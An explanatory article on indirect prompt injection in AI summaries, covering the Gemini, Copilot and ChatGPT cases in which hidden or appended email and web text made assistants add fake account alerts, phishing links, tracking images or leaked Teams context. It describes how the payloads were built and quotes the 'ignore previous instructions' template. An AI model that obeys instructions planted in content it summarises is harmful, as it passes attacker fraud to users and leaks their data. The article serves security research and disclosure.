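# Fake security alerts and callback phone numbers planted in AI email summaries

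## How can the text of an email control its own AI summary?

Many mail programs now have a summary feature, which uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to condense an email or thread into a few lines. The sender can write part of an email for the model instead of the recipient, to get a sentence of the sender's choosing into the summary. A planted alert is such a sentence made to look like a security warning.

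*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) shows how hidden text in an email can add a fake security alert to the email's AI summary. The demonstration, published for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in generative AI, uses a routine email in Gmail. The email contains a warning in white type of size zero, next to an instruction for Gemini, Google's AI model, to put the warning at the end of its answer. The visible email mentions no password or phone number, but when the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini gives an ordinary summary and then adds the warning. It says that the recipient's Gmail password has been compromised and that they should phone a certain number and quote a reference code. In a real attack, the number would belong to the attacker.

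### From the inbox to the summary

Most email is sent as HTML, the markup language of web pages, which combines the words of a message with tags and style rules for displaying them. The mail program applies these rules to produce what the reader sees. If a rule sets some text to font size zero, the reader can't see that text, but it is still in the file.

A summary feature starts from the file. Its software has to pull the text out of the message first, and there are several ways to do that. It can hand over the whole HTML, tags included. It can strip the tags and keep every word between them, or it can work out what a reader would actually see and throw the rest away. (Many emails also carry a separate plain-text version of the body, which need not match the HTML. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) describes phishers who exploit the mismatch to get past security filters that check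 only the simpler version.)

Unless the software removes text that the screen would not show, the model receives text that the recipient never sees. Figueroa reports that the model received the raw markup in the Gemini demonstration. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, the security company Permiso's account of its tests on Microsoft's assistant Copilot, similarly describes how styling tricks hide text from the recipient but leave it in the content sent to the model.

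The software then combines the email's text with instructions from the operator, the company that runs the feature. These instructions might ask for a short, neutral summary that mentions any deadlines. The model receives the instructions and email as one long piece of text, called the prompt. It continues the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and this continuation is the summary.

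Last, the email program displays the summary. In Outlook, it appears at the top of the thread and may include numbered citations that link to particular emails, according to Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook*. Gmail also puts its summary above the conversation. Google tells users that Gemini may decline to summarise a malicious email or may leave out the malicious part. If no check along the way removes the attacker's line, it appears in the same box as the genuine part of the summary.

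The text of any email becomes part of the prompt when an AI summarizes it, so an attacker can use an email to add a line to the summary, where senders cannot normally write. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system or include a link or attachment. The attack works only if the model follows an instruction contained in the email it is summarizing.

### Instructions and data in one prompt

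*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces this fault back to the buffer overflows of the 1990s, where a single channel also carried both commands and data, and an attacker's data ended up acting as a command. The closest relative is SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of database code into a web form and a careless site runs it. Engineers found a proper fix for SQL injection because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets a program set the command beforehand and treat whatever the visitor types as data, even if it looks like code.

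Nothing in the grammar of natural language marks one sentence of a prompt as an instruction and the next as data, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix. He argues that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the system follows the line as though the recruiter had written it.

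This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that a model will process, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had written them. Microsoft calls it cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, when most people pictured a user typing the hostile text into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first academic statement of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once an application fetches outside text for its model, anyone who can write that text can steer the model remotely.

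The researchers tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which had a browser sidebar that could summarise the page on screen. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. The researchers also listed email as a delivery route, with AI-equipped mail programs as a target, and raised the possibility that an attacker could make a model misreport an email's contents. The Gmail demonstration came more than two years later.

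Developers try to separate instructions from outside material by wrapping each stretch of the prompt in markers that give its role (operator, user or outside material). They train the model to use information from outside material but not follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal states of several models to test whether the markers work. They used probes, small classifiers that estimate from the model's internal state at each token which role the model has assigned to it. They trained the probes on identical passages in different markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they took a short conversation about gardening, including the model's own written reasoning, and labelled all of it as text from the user.

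The label made almost no difference. The probe scored the reasoning passages as 85% "the model's own reasoning" and 2% "user". Writing in the style of a role had the same effect inside the model as that role's label, and when the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. The researchers also tested the effect on behaviour by adding forged reasoning to harmful requests. The forgeries succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after another model reworded them to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument.

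The payload in the Gemini demonstration, the part of the email meant to steer the model, addressed Gemini by name and posed as a directive from an administrator. Figueroa thinks Gemini gave the administrator's tag a higher priority. Ye and colleagues did not test Gemini, but if their findings also apply to it, the tag needs no special status in Google's software, and the passage would only have to sound like someone with authority.

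Models don't obey every order they come across. In another of their experiments, an AI agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. A plain fake command worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it worked in 26%. With forged reasoning added, success rates ranged from 56 to 70%. A request to end a summary with a security notice may well be harder for a model to recognise as hostile than an order to upload secrets, because it asks only for a sentence and resembles the formatting instructions that operators routinely give.

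### Hidden text, and payloads in plain view

Hidden text is in an email's code, but styling or encoding keeps the reader from seeing it. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for such text in documents, lists text in the same colour as the background as the most common method. It also lists tiny or zero-size text, elements that the code marks as not for display, full transparency, text underneath an image, and text positioned far off the page.

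Text can also be hidden through its encoding instead of its styling. The Unicode standard, which assigns a number to every character a computer can handle, includes characters with no visible shape. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a survey of hidden text on the code-sharing site GitHub, looked for several kinds, including zero-width characters and a block of "tag" characters. If a summary feature strips the styling when it extracts an email's text, a sentence written in white becomes indistinguishable from the sentences around it. Invisible characters don't depend on styling, so they stay in the extracted text and remain invisible.

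People hid text in emails before AI was used to summarise them. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* found substantial invisible passages in 59 of the phishing emails it examined, or about 15%. These passages were mostly harmless prose, often copied from legitimate sources, and were meant to make a fraudulent message look respectable to a filter. A payload aimed at an AI summary is hidden in the same way, but the visible email is bland and the hidden text carries the fraud.

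Hiding the text only serves to keep the recipient from seeing it. The model also reads ordinary black type, so an attacker can leave the text visible if the recipient won't read that far. People ask for summaries of long messages because they would rather not read them, and few people reach the bottom of a long thread, below the signatures, legal notices and quoted replies. Permiso worked with text appended to the end of emails.

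A summary can repeat a fake alert without any injection. If an email openly tells its reader that a password has leaked and that they should call a number, an accurate summary would mention both. A careful summary would report them as the sender's claims, however. An injected payload is meant to remove that attribution, so that the warning seems to come from the assistant or the company behind it.

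### Early measurements on web pages

Verma and Yadav's *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) was an early attempt to measure how often hidden text affects an AI summary, though it used web pages instead of emails. The researchers built 282 pages in styles such as blogs, product listings and news articles. Half were clean, and each of the others carried an instruction in one of eight places in the HTML, picked at random. An automated browser recorded the full code and visible text of every page, and the researchers gave both to the model and asked for a one-paragraph summary. The instructions were harmless, such as one that asked for the summary in the voice of a pirate, which the model produced.

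The two models were Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT. Verma and Yadav checked by hand whether the instruction had affected each summary. It had for 41 of the 140 pages with Llama (29%) and 22 with Gemma (16%).

| Where the instruction was | Successes, Llama 4 Scout | Successes, Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Description tag in the page's header | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent block | 10 | 9 |
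| Hidden script element | 2 | 0 |
| Undisplayed block, encoded attribute, screen-reader label, image description | 0 | 0 |

If the random draw split the pages roughly evenly, each placement got about 18, and the description tag must have worked almost every time with Llama. The zeros for the undisplayed block are harder to explain, because it sits in the code much as a transparent block does, and both models received the code. The groups are too small to give the ranking of placements much weight. The overall rates are more reliable, but they describe models that received full HTML with no filter, and the worst any payload did was change the tone or content of a paragraph.

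A larger and later study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), found that models followed planted instructions less often. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for instructions that real sites had aimed at AI systems, and confirmed about 15,000. Some 70% of them were in parts of the HTML that browsers don't display. The study then ran 5,200 summarising trials, with 13 models and four ways of presenting a page. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Where the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1%.

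That contrast is relevant to email because it concerns the extraction step. A model may give less weight to an HTML comment that still has its comment marks. Once the email is converted to plain text, the comment looks like any other sentence in the message. Stripping the tags while keeping all the words may therefore help the attacker most, even more than passing on the raw code.

The low rates also need careful interpretation, because nearly all the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were blunt attempts to override the model's task. The most common templates told the model to ignore its previous instructions and do something else, such as print random numbers. Someone who writes for one particular mail assistant, and can test wordings on their own account until one works, has better odds than someone who puts generic instructions on a web page for any model that reads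 it.

### Summaries on request and automatic summaries

A payload does nothing until a model processes the email. In the Gemini demonstration, the recipient triggered this with a click. TechSpot reported at the time that the attack exploited summaries that run without user action, but the steps Figueroa lists include the click. The confusion is understandable, since Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025) announced in late May of that year that summaries would start to appear automatically on phones, above messages "where a summary is helpful, such as longer email threads".

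Gmail has since made automatic summaries the norm for long conversations. At first, only paying customers got them. Free accounts in the United States got them in January 2026, and by June they were reaching free accounts worldwide, as Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) reported, though its writer saw them on only a few threads. On 10 November Google (2026) began extending them to all adult users with work or school accounts, on by default. The summaries depend on a setting called smart features. Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*, an earlier version of its help page, lists the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as places where that setting is off by default for Workspace. Emails without an automatic summary still have the button.

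Outlook summarizes an email only when the user selects "Summary by Copilot" or "Summarize", or taps the Copilot icon on a phone. Microsoft has made the button available to more users through Copilot Chat, but they still have to click it. Apple's Mail program is the most automatic. According to Apple, when its AI features are on, a short summary appears under each unread email in the inbox, so the model has processed the message before the recipient opens it. The fuller summary still takes a click.

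When a summary appears only on request, most copies of an attacker's email are wasted because many recipients never use the summary button. The attacker also cannot tell which recipients do, or whether they will ask in Outlook itself, in the Copilot pane beside it or in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Those who do ask are promising targets because they have chosen to read the summary and quite possibly nothing else. When summaries are automatic, opening the thread is enough to display the fake warning, so it also reaches people who never decided to rely on an assistant.

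Gmail mostly adds automatic summaries to long threads, which reduces that advantage. A stranger's first email is usually a single message, the kind least likely to be summarized automatically, though *Android Authority* reported seeing automatic summaries on individual emails. An attacker who wants an automatic summary has a better chance in an existing conversation, for instance by replying from a mailbox they have taken over. Apple previews every unread message, including a stranger's first, but the previews are short, so a warning with a phone number might be left out in favor of the email's other content.

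## What did the July 2025 Gemini disclosure show?

Figueroa's post of 10 July 2025 made the planted alert in Gmail widely known, but the finding was about five months older. 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), the short case record behind the post, lists 4 February as the disclosure date. It does not make clear whether Google learned of the flaw then or only 0DIN did.

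The record credits a researcher who uses the name blurrylogic. Figueroa, a manager at 0DIN, wrote the public account, which opens by attributing the demonstration to a researcher who submitted it. Some reporters confused the two. Kovacs, in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, names Figueroa as the finder, but iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* mentions an unnamed researcher, and Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) gives the name blurrylogic. Johnivan (2025), in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries*, attributes the phrase "clever and unorthodox tactics" to the "anonymous researcher", but it comes from 0DIN's stock definition of a category of attacks.

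### From the hidden text to the phone call

Figueroa divides the attack into five steps. The attacker writes the email, sends it through ordinary channels and waits for the recipient to ask Gemini for a summary. Gemini then adds the fake warning to the summary, and the recipient believes it and calls the number in it. During the call, the attacker can ask for the recipient's password or start a longer fraud.

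The last step is a prediction, since Figueroa reports no calls or victims. Figueroa also writes that spam filters detect only harmless prose, but describes no test against a filter. A filter could look for the payload in the email's code, and Figueroa advises security teams to quarantine emails that contain zero-size or white text.

The payload begins with its concealment. The type is both white and of size zero, so it would stay out of sight even if a mail program ignored one of the two settings. Inside this styling, a tag imitating an administrator's markup encloses an order to Gemini. The order addresses Gemini by name, tells it that it has to include a message, and specifies the end of the response as the place for it. The message is the alert itself: the word "WARNING" in capitals, a sentence about the compromised password, a toll-free number, and a reference code of the kind a support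 desk might issue. (The code in the demonstration is an old programmers' joke, a hexadecimal number that spells two English words. A real attacker would presumably choose something duller.)

The attacker asks for the message at the end, so the recipient still gets the genuine summary, followed by the warning. Figueroa reports that Gemini reproduced the attacker's text word for word. Exact copying matters more for this alert than for most false statements in a summary, because one wrong digit in the phone number would ruin the attack, even though a model could safely paraphrase the claim about the password.

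The steps in Figueroa's post cover only the summary button above a message, but 0DIN's case record describes a different trigger, in which the victim asks Gemini to summarise their unread emails. The two methods may not be equally useful to an attacker. The button gives the model a single email or thread, so the alert appears next to the message that caused it. In a summary of many unread emails, the attacker's line would sit among summaries of messages from colleagues and banks, and the recipient would have a harder time tracing it.

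### The demonstrations of 2024

Figueroa acknowledges that others had reported similar attacks on Gemini the year before. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, reported several of them. In an early one, which SC Media covered, its researchers put instructions into a Google Drive document, and Gemini asked for a password when a user wanted to see the document.

The closest precursor appeared on 25 September 2024. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) described sending themselves a joke email whose text told Gemini to greet the user as "Admiral Clucken", make chicken noises and recite a poem. When they asked the Gemini sidebar in Gmail about it, Gemini followed the instructions. They then wrote a second email with a false password alert in white text, and Gemini told the user to change their password at a web address that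 resembled Google's. The researchers had replaced the full stops in the address with a similar Arabic character to keep Gmail from turning it into a link.

Martin and Yeung's earlier attack already had most of the elements of the 2025 one, including the white text and the compromised-password warning. The 2025 version gives a phone number instead of a web address. It also puts the alert below a normal summary, which gives users less reason to be suspicious. Martin and Yeung's payload told Gemini not to disclose the email's contents, so users who asked about a message received only a security warning, which some would find odd.

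Martin and Yeung also tested other Google products. They put a payload in a presentation's speaker notes, and when the user opened the sidebar, Gemini in Slides automatically produced a poem built from the words of a 1980s pop song instead of a summary. In Drive, a planted document changed Gemini's summary of a separate document about bananas, and another test succeeded with a file shared from a different account. Figueroa asserts that the July 2025 technique also applies to Docs, Slides and Drive search. The post includes no test of this, but Martin and Yeung's HiddenLayer results make it plausible.

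Google closed HiddenLayer's report on the Gmail attack as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". It gave a similar answer about Slides and said it already knew of the issue. Google had therefore seen a hidden payload produce a false password alert in Gmail months before blurrylogic's submission, and had decided not to treat it as a security flaw.

### One success and a few retests

In the July disclosure, Figueroa shows that the attack worked but gives no success rate or number of trials, so Gemini may have added the warning every time or once in twenty attempts. The post does not identify the model version. It also describes no test on real users, so its claim that victims trust the notice is an assumption. Even a small set of counted trials would have helped, such as the one later run by Forcepoint, a security company. Forcepoint put a clean email and an injected email through a vulnerable test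 summariser ten times each, and the injection succeeded in all ten runs.

Other people tried the technique on Gemini, and their results make a fluke unlikely. Kev Breen, who directs threat research at the security training company Immersive, showed IT Brew's *In summary* screenshots of it working on 15 July, five days after the post. His result differed in that Gemini's answer began, "This email includes a hidden warning in the signature."

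That opening line tells the reader that the warning came from the email, which partly defeats a payload's purpose of hiding the source. A wary reader would take it as a sign of fraud. A less wary reader might think Gemini had found an important notice they would otherwise have missed, so it is hard to say how much protection the line gives.

A reporter for the Australian publication Information Age got Gemini to display a password alert with a link to a phishing site instead of a phone number. The reporter also found that planted instructions worked in the summaries Gmail generated automatically for longer threads, which suggests that the attack did not always require the user to click for a summary.

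Joey Melo, a researcher at the AI security company Pangea, tested a wider range of instructions on his own account and published the results on 17 July in *Phishing for Gemini: Invisible Instructions to Manipulate Email Summaries* (2025). Gemini gave false information about an email's sender, called the user lazy for wanting a summary, and revealed its guidelines for writing email summaries. When the user sent a follow-up message, such as a request to elaborate, it also generated images and added events to the calendar.

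The false sender information could help a fraudster even without an alert, because a summary that makes the sender look legitimate might make the rest of the email more convincing. The guidelines could help someone write a better payload by imitating the instructions Gemini normally receives. However, Melo chose which successes to show, and neither his account nor the two press reports give the number of failed attempts. Together with the original demonstration, his examples show that hidden text could affect Gemini's summaries in July 2025, but not how often an attack would have succeeded.

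### Why did Gemini follow the payload?

Figueroa offers three explanations, which the demonstration supports to different degrees. The demonstration is strong evidence for the first, indirect prompt injection, because the visible email contained no warning but the summary included the attacker's exact wording in the position specified in the payload.

Under the heading "context over-trust", Figueroa argues that safeguards mostly examine the text a user can see, while the model receives the raw markup. The demonstration shows that hidden text reached the model, but Figueroa inferred what the safeguards examined. Testing that inference would require sending Gemini the same payload in ordinary black type. If Gemini rejected the visible version and followed the hidden one, the concealment would have defeated a safeguard. If it followed both, the concealment would have fooled only the human reader.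 Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, raised a similar possibility with IT Brew, asking what would happen if an attacker put a visible command in a 20-page email, or made the type grey instead of white.

In Breen's retest, Gemini described the warning as hidden. It would have had little basis for that if it had received only plain text, so some of the styling probably reached it along with the words. The payload's own wording might also have revealed that the warning was hidden.

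The last explanation, authority framing, is the most speculative. Developers generally want a model to prioritize the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) over the user's requests, and both over anything in an outside document. Figueroa claims that the administrator tag, or phrasing that addresses Gemini and tells it what it has to do, exploits this ranking, and that Gemini's "prompt-parser" treats the passage as a higher-priority directive. An outsider could gather evidence for this claim about Google's internal system by sending the payload many times with and without the tag and comparing the results, but the post reports no such comparison. The payload also combined the tag with the direct address, so its success doesn't establish which of them helped, or whether either did.

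Kovacs went further than Figueroa and wrote that the message "needs to be wrapped" in the tags. Martin and Yeung's earlier attack is evidence against this, because it used no administrator tag. They opened their payloads with control tokens, the special markers that separate messages in a model's prompt, followed by a label that made the text look like a system message. They describe the tokens as "not essential", but say they often help make an injection stronger. Imitating authority may well improve an attacker's chances, but no single tag seems to be necessary.

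Research on other models supports the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues also tested the mislabelled gardening conversation with every role marker removed. The probes still recovered the correct roles from the style of the text alone, which suggests that models do not depend on the markers to tell who is speaking. A model might therefore treat a hidden passage that sounds like an administrator as if an administrator had written it, even with no tag around it. 0DIN's label for the attack, "deceptive formatting", fits this explanation, since the definition requires only that the text fabricate the appearance of system instructions.

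In the published example, the false administrator tag is written as HTML, so if Gmail's software had stripped out the HTML tags before passing the text to Gemini, it would probably have removed that tag too. Gemini would have seen only a sentence telling it to include a message. The attack could have worked either way, but the claim about the tag's priority depends on Gemini having received the raw markup.

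### A "Moderate" risk

0DIN rated the finding "Moderate" on its Social Impact Score, which ranks flaws by the severity of their possible consequences. Moderate is the second of five levels, which run from minimal to critical. The lowest level is for nuisances, such as getting past a profanity filter in a private conversation. The moderate level covers misinformation and "low-stakes safety risks", and its examples include a model that gives doses of common medicines without the full context or leaks someone's mobile number. 0DIN's case record separately lists the severity as medium.

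Figueroa explains the rating by saying that an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each victim would still have to act. In the demonstration, the victim has to ask for a summary, believe it and make a call. This is a fair reason to rank the flaw below one that leaks a mailbox without the owner's help. It is a weaker reason to call the stakes low, since ordinary phishing also depends on the victim's cooperation and people lose accounts and money to it. The examples on the scale mostly concern harm contained in the model's answer, while the serious harm from a planted alert would come later, during the phone call. The rating also does not measure how often the payload works.

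### Google's reply

Google told Kovacs it had seen no evidence that attackers had used this specific method. A spokesperson called defence against prompt injection "a continued priority" and said the company had deployed "numerous strong defenses", including safeguards against harmful or misleading responses. Google was also training its models on simulated attacks. The spokesperson did not dispute the demonstration or announce a fix for it.

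Johnivan reported that the researcher and 0DIN knew of no verified cases either, and Xu told IT Brew that he had not seen any such active attacks. The headline of HotHardware's *Warning, Google Workspace Users* nevertheless described the exploit as "in the wild". Security researchers normally reserve that phrase for attacks on real targets, but the public evidence in July 2025 consisted of demonstrations.

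Press accounts also differed on what Google had done in response. Android Authority said in its opening summary that Google had updated its models to recognise such prompts, and reported that the company described its defences shortly after 0DIN's publication. The measures it described were general and continuing, such as adding to a collection of known malicious prompts and removing suspicious links from summaries. iTnews, following Figueroa, dated Google's detailed mitigations to June, the month before the post. Figueroa said the technique still worked after Google had published them. Johnivan, citing the security publication Dark Reading, noted that Google had not fully implemented every safeguard, and Google said it would add more in the following months.

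Google was already testing Gemini against malicious emails, but for leaks of private information rather than false alerts. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report from the same month, describes a test in which an attacker sends an email and the user asks for a summary of it. The attack counts as successful if Gemini sends the user's private information to the attacker's address, and as unsuccessful if Gemini keeps to the user's request and gives a simple summary. A normal summary with a false alert at the end fits neither description, because the attacker has influenced the answer without obtaining private information. The report's finding that Gemini 2.0 models were becoming more resilient to some kinds of injection is therefore weak evidence about planted alerts.

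The July statement was still a change from 2024, when Google had classed HiddenLayer's false alert as intended behaviour. But Google declined to fix ASCII smuggling, which uses invisible characters to hide instructions that Gemini can read when it summarises an email. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google considered the problem social engineering, the manipulation of people, and not a security issue. That reasoning resembles the case for 0DIN's moderate rating, because both rest partly on the victim having to act.

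Google later described how it handles findings like blurrylogic's. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that the company looks for newly disclosed attacks in blogs, press releases and social media, reproduces them, and assigns each new vulnerability to a team. It then generates variants of the attack to train and test its defences. In urgent cases, engineers can add a narrow rule to block a particular pattern while the slower retraining continues.

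The Gmail alert finding received enough coverage that it should have entered this process, but Gavish does not mention it or confirm a fix. A fix might have covered only the published payload and close variants. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and reports that training has made Gemini significantly better at disregarding injected instructions. Google measures the improvement by running simulated attacks on Gmail and other Workspace applications with and without each defence, but the post does not give the figures.

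## How reliably does it work, and on which assistants?

Nobody appears to have published a success rate for planted alerts in a commercial mail assistant. Permiso got fake alerts into answers from Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, but didn't report how many attempts succeeded. Forcepoint did report counts, but for attacks on a summariser it had built for the purpose, and its payload changed an invoice amount and a date instead of adding a warning.

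### Copilot on three surfaces

In its study published on 12 March 2026, Permiso asked Copilot to summarise emails through Outlook's "Summarize" button, the Copilot side panel in Outlook, and Teams.

The researchers first tried a blunt payload. The end of an email addressed Copilot by name and told it to finish its answer with a superhero film catchphrase in bold. The design was much like that of the 2025 Gemini payload, without the administrator tag or the fraud. Outlook's button flagged the content as suspicious and gave no summary.

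Then they put more legitimate content before the order, which made the email longer and more natural, and the results began to vary by interface. The Outlook button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The side panel mostly ignored the order or refused to follow it, although it complied with some mail programs. Copilot in Teams produced the result an attacker would want, a normal summary followed by the planted text.

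Permiso does not explain why the longer email worked better. Copilot's detector may score the email as a whole, which would make an instruction harder to detect when it is only a small part of a long message. Or the model may be more likely to follow a formatting request that comes after several paragraphs of business text. The first explanation calls for a detector that scans each passage separately and the second for a better-trained model, but the published results fit both.

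The differences between surfaces are also unexplained. Microsoft may give each surface its own standing instructions, checks or way of extracting text from an email. The side panel offers a small clue, since it behaved differently in different mail programs. If the panel uses the same model in every program, the difference probably comes from how each program prepares the email or displays the answer.

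Permiso's tests establish that Copilot could repeat planted text on some surfaces in early 2026, but they are weaker evidence for how the three surfaces rank. Permiso describes its results with words like "sometimes" and "in most cases", and gives neither the number of attempts nor the number of successes. A model's output can vary between attempts, so in a handful of tries one surface could look safer than another by luck. The testers' impression that Teams was the weakest of the three is reasonable, but nobody outside Permiso can say how large the gap was.

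These differences matter because few users know about them. Permiso points out that people think of Copilot as one thing and end up using whichever surface gives them an answer. Someone who gets a refusal from the Outlook button, the strictest surface, might take it as a warning about the email. But they might also take it as a glitch and ask again in Teams, where Copilot is most likely to follow the planted instructions.

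### An alert with a link, and a search through Teams messages

After showing that Copilot would repeat a harmless line, the researchers replaced that line with a security alert. The resulting summary began with an ordinary account of the email, followed by an "Action Required" section about a sign-in from an unrecognised device. This section urged the reader to secure their account and included a link formatted like a button. The researchers do not specify which Copilot interface produced this summary.

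The alert contained a link but no phone number. In principle an attacker could replace the link with a number, since the model would only have to copy different text. Permiso did not test this, and a product may well treat the two differently, because software can recognise a link, check where it leads and refuse to make it clickable, whereas a phone number is plain text.

Unlike a phone number alone, a link can also carry information out. Copilot can search a user's Teams chats, meeting notes and stored files, depending on the licence and permissions, so the researchers wrote a payload that asked for some of this material. In one screenshot, the user asks only for an email summary, and Copilot replies that it will look up the last two Teams messages with a named colleague. Permiso reports that Copilot then put recent internal context into the web address of a link supplied by the attacker,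 so clicking the link would send that text to the attacker's server.

The theft still requires the user to click the link. Permiso calls the route realistic but not guaranteed, because it depends on what Copilot can retrieve, how the program displays links, and whether the organisation's controls rewrite or block them. The researchers observed Copilot retrieving the text and producing a link that contained it. They say they confirmed "conceptually" the last stage, in which a user clicks and the text leaves the company.

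Users could also notice the attack, because Copilot announced the search before answering. Someone who had asked for a summary and read that Copilot was about to fetch their messages with a colleague would have some reason to stop, though many people skip lines like that.

The same ability could make a planted alert more convincing, even if the attacker steals no data. An outsider usually doesn't know what the recipient discussed yesterday or with whom, but can write a payload that instructs the assistant to add those details. Permiso raises the possibility of using internal context this way. A warning that mentioned a real colleague would be harder to dismiss as bulk fraud, even though the attacker had never seen the colleague's name.

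### Microsoft's repair

Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft acknowledged the report on 26 January, and the researchers supplied more test cases for all three surfaces on a call the next day. By 28 January, Microsoft had reproduced the behaviour, classified it as cross-prompt injection and started planning a fix. A phased rollout had begun by 17 February and reached every affected surface by 11 March, 47 days after the report.

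On 12 March Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and credited Andi Ahmeti of Permiso with the discovery. Google had responded differently to HiddenLayer in 2024, when it classed a false password alert in Gmail as intended behaviour. Microsoft treated its flaw as a vulnerability even though, as in the Gmail case, the victim had to ask for a summary and then act on it.

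It is less clear what the repair changed. According to Permiso's timeline, Microsoft traced part of the problem to "rendering and link-handling behavior in certain client environments", then developed mitigations across the affected surfaces. Rendering is how a program turns the model's output into what appears on screen. A repair to rendering or link handling could disable a planted link, or stop it from carrying stolen text, without making the model less likely to repeat an attacker's sentence.

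This gap matters for callback phishing. If Microsoft also made Copilot ignore planted instructions, or added a check for them, the repair may have stopped alerts with phone numbers too, but if it mainly dealt with links, a plain-text alert would still get through. Permiso published the day after the rollout finished and does not describe repeating its tests on the repaired product, with either a link or a phone number.

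### A fake account alert in ChatGPT

Eleven weeks later, on 29 May 2026, the same company, Permiso, published *ChatGPhish*, which showed a planted alert in a summary of a web page rather than an email. The victim opened the page containing the payload in Firefox and used the browser's option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT gave a genuine summary, then added a notice that someone had connected a new device to the user's account. The notice included the names of a browser and a place, and a link to click.

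The researchers wrote the payload as a formatting rule that required every answer to have two sections, one for the summary and one for the account notice. They also wrote that the rule took priority over other instructions. As in the Gemini demonstration, the user still got the summary they asked for, and the payload resembled an operator's ordinary formatting instructions.

In the first scenario, the page was a README, the introductory document of a software project on GitHub. To check that the result wasn't specific to GitHub, the researchers put the payload near the bottom of an ordinary landing page about Kosovo that they hosted themselves. ChatGPT again summarised the page properly and then displayed the attacker's link, this time under a heading for additional resources. Permiso does not consider this a Firefox bug, because the browser only passes the page to ChatGPT.

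The first fault is that the model follows an instruction from the page. The second is that ChatGPT's web interface then treats the result as its own content. The interface renders Markdown, a notation that marks links and images with brackets and other punctuation. If an attacker's Markdown reaches the answer, the interface makes the link clickable and fetches the image automatically, without labeling either as coming from the page.

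Permiso used the image fetching in two further versions. One placed a QR code inside the account notice, so that the victim would scan it with a phone and land on the attacker's site without seeing the address written out. Desktop browser checks also miss the address. The other version used an image hosted on the researchers' server, which recorded the user's IP address, browser type and the time whenever ChatGPT displayed the answer. An attacker could use that record to learn that someone had just summarised the page, without the person clicking anything.

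Blocking remote images and disabling links would defeat the QR code, the tracker and the clickable link, but would leave the sentence about a new device and any phone number written after it. In that respect, the callback version is the most basic form of the attack and depends only on the model following the planted instructions.

Permiso stresses that the web version, unlike email, bypasses mail gateways and spam filters and doesn't require the victim to receive anything. However, an attacker can send an email to a chosen person, but with a web page has to wait for someone to visit it and ask for a summary. README files and help articles are decent bait because people often want them summarized.

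Permiso submitted its first report to OpenAI on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a company that runs disclosure programmes. OpenAI replied the next day that the report lacked enough detail to reproduce the problem, and on 1 May the researchers filed a revised version with fuller steps and screenshots. The new title dropped cross-site scripting, a more serious kind of flaw in which an attacker's code runs in the victim's browser, and focused on data leakage and phishing. The revised report was first marked "Not Applicable" and later a duplicate of an earlier submission. On 7 May the two sides were still discussing the problem's impact.

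eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded on 31 May that OpenAI did not seem to have fixed the problem. It based this on the disclosure timeline and did not describe a test of its own. It also took the "Not Reproducible" reply as a sign that OpenAI knew of the issue, but the duplicate label is better evidence, since it implies that somebody had reported the same thing before. There seems to have been no public announcement of a fix since then. OpenAI could have changed the behaviour quietly, as companies often do with online services, so the silence does not show that the attack still works.

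Permiso again gives no success rate. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), an article by a company that sells software-management tools, reports that the news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication. If so, the result is less likely to be a fluke, but we still don't know whether the alert appears in most summaries or in a few.

### Ten runs out of ten on an unguarded summariser

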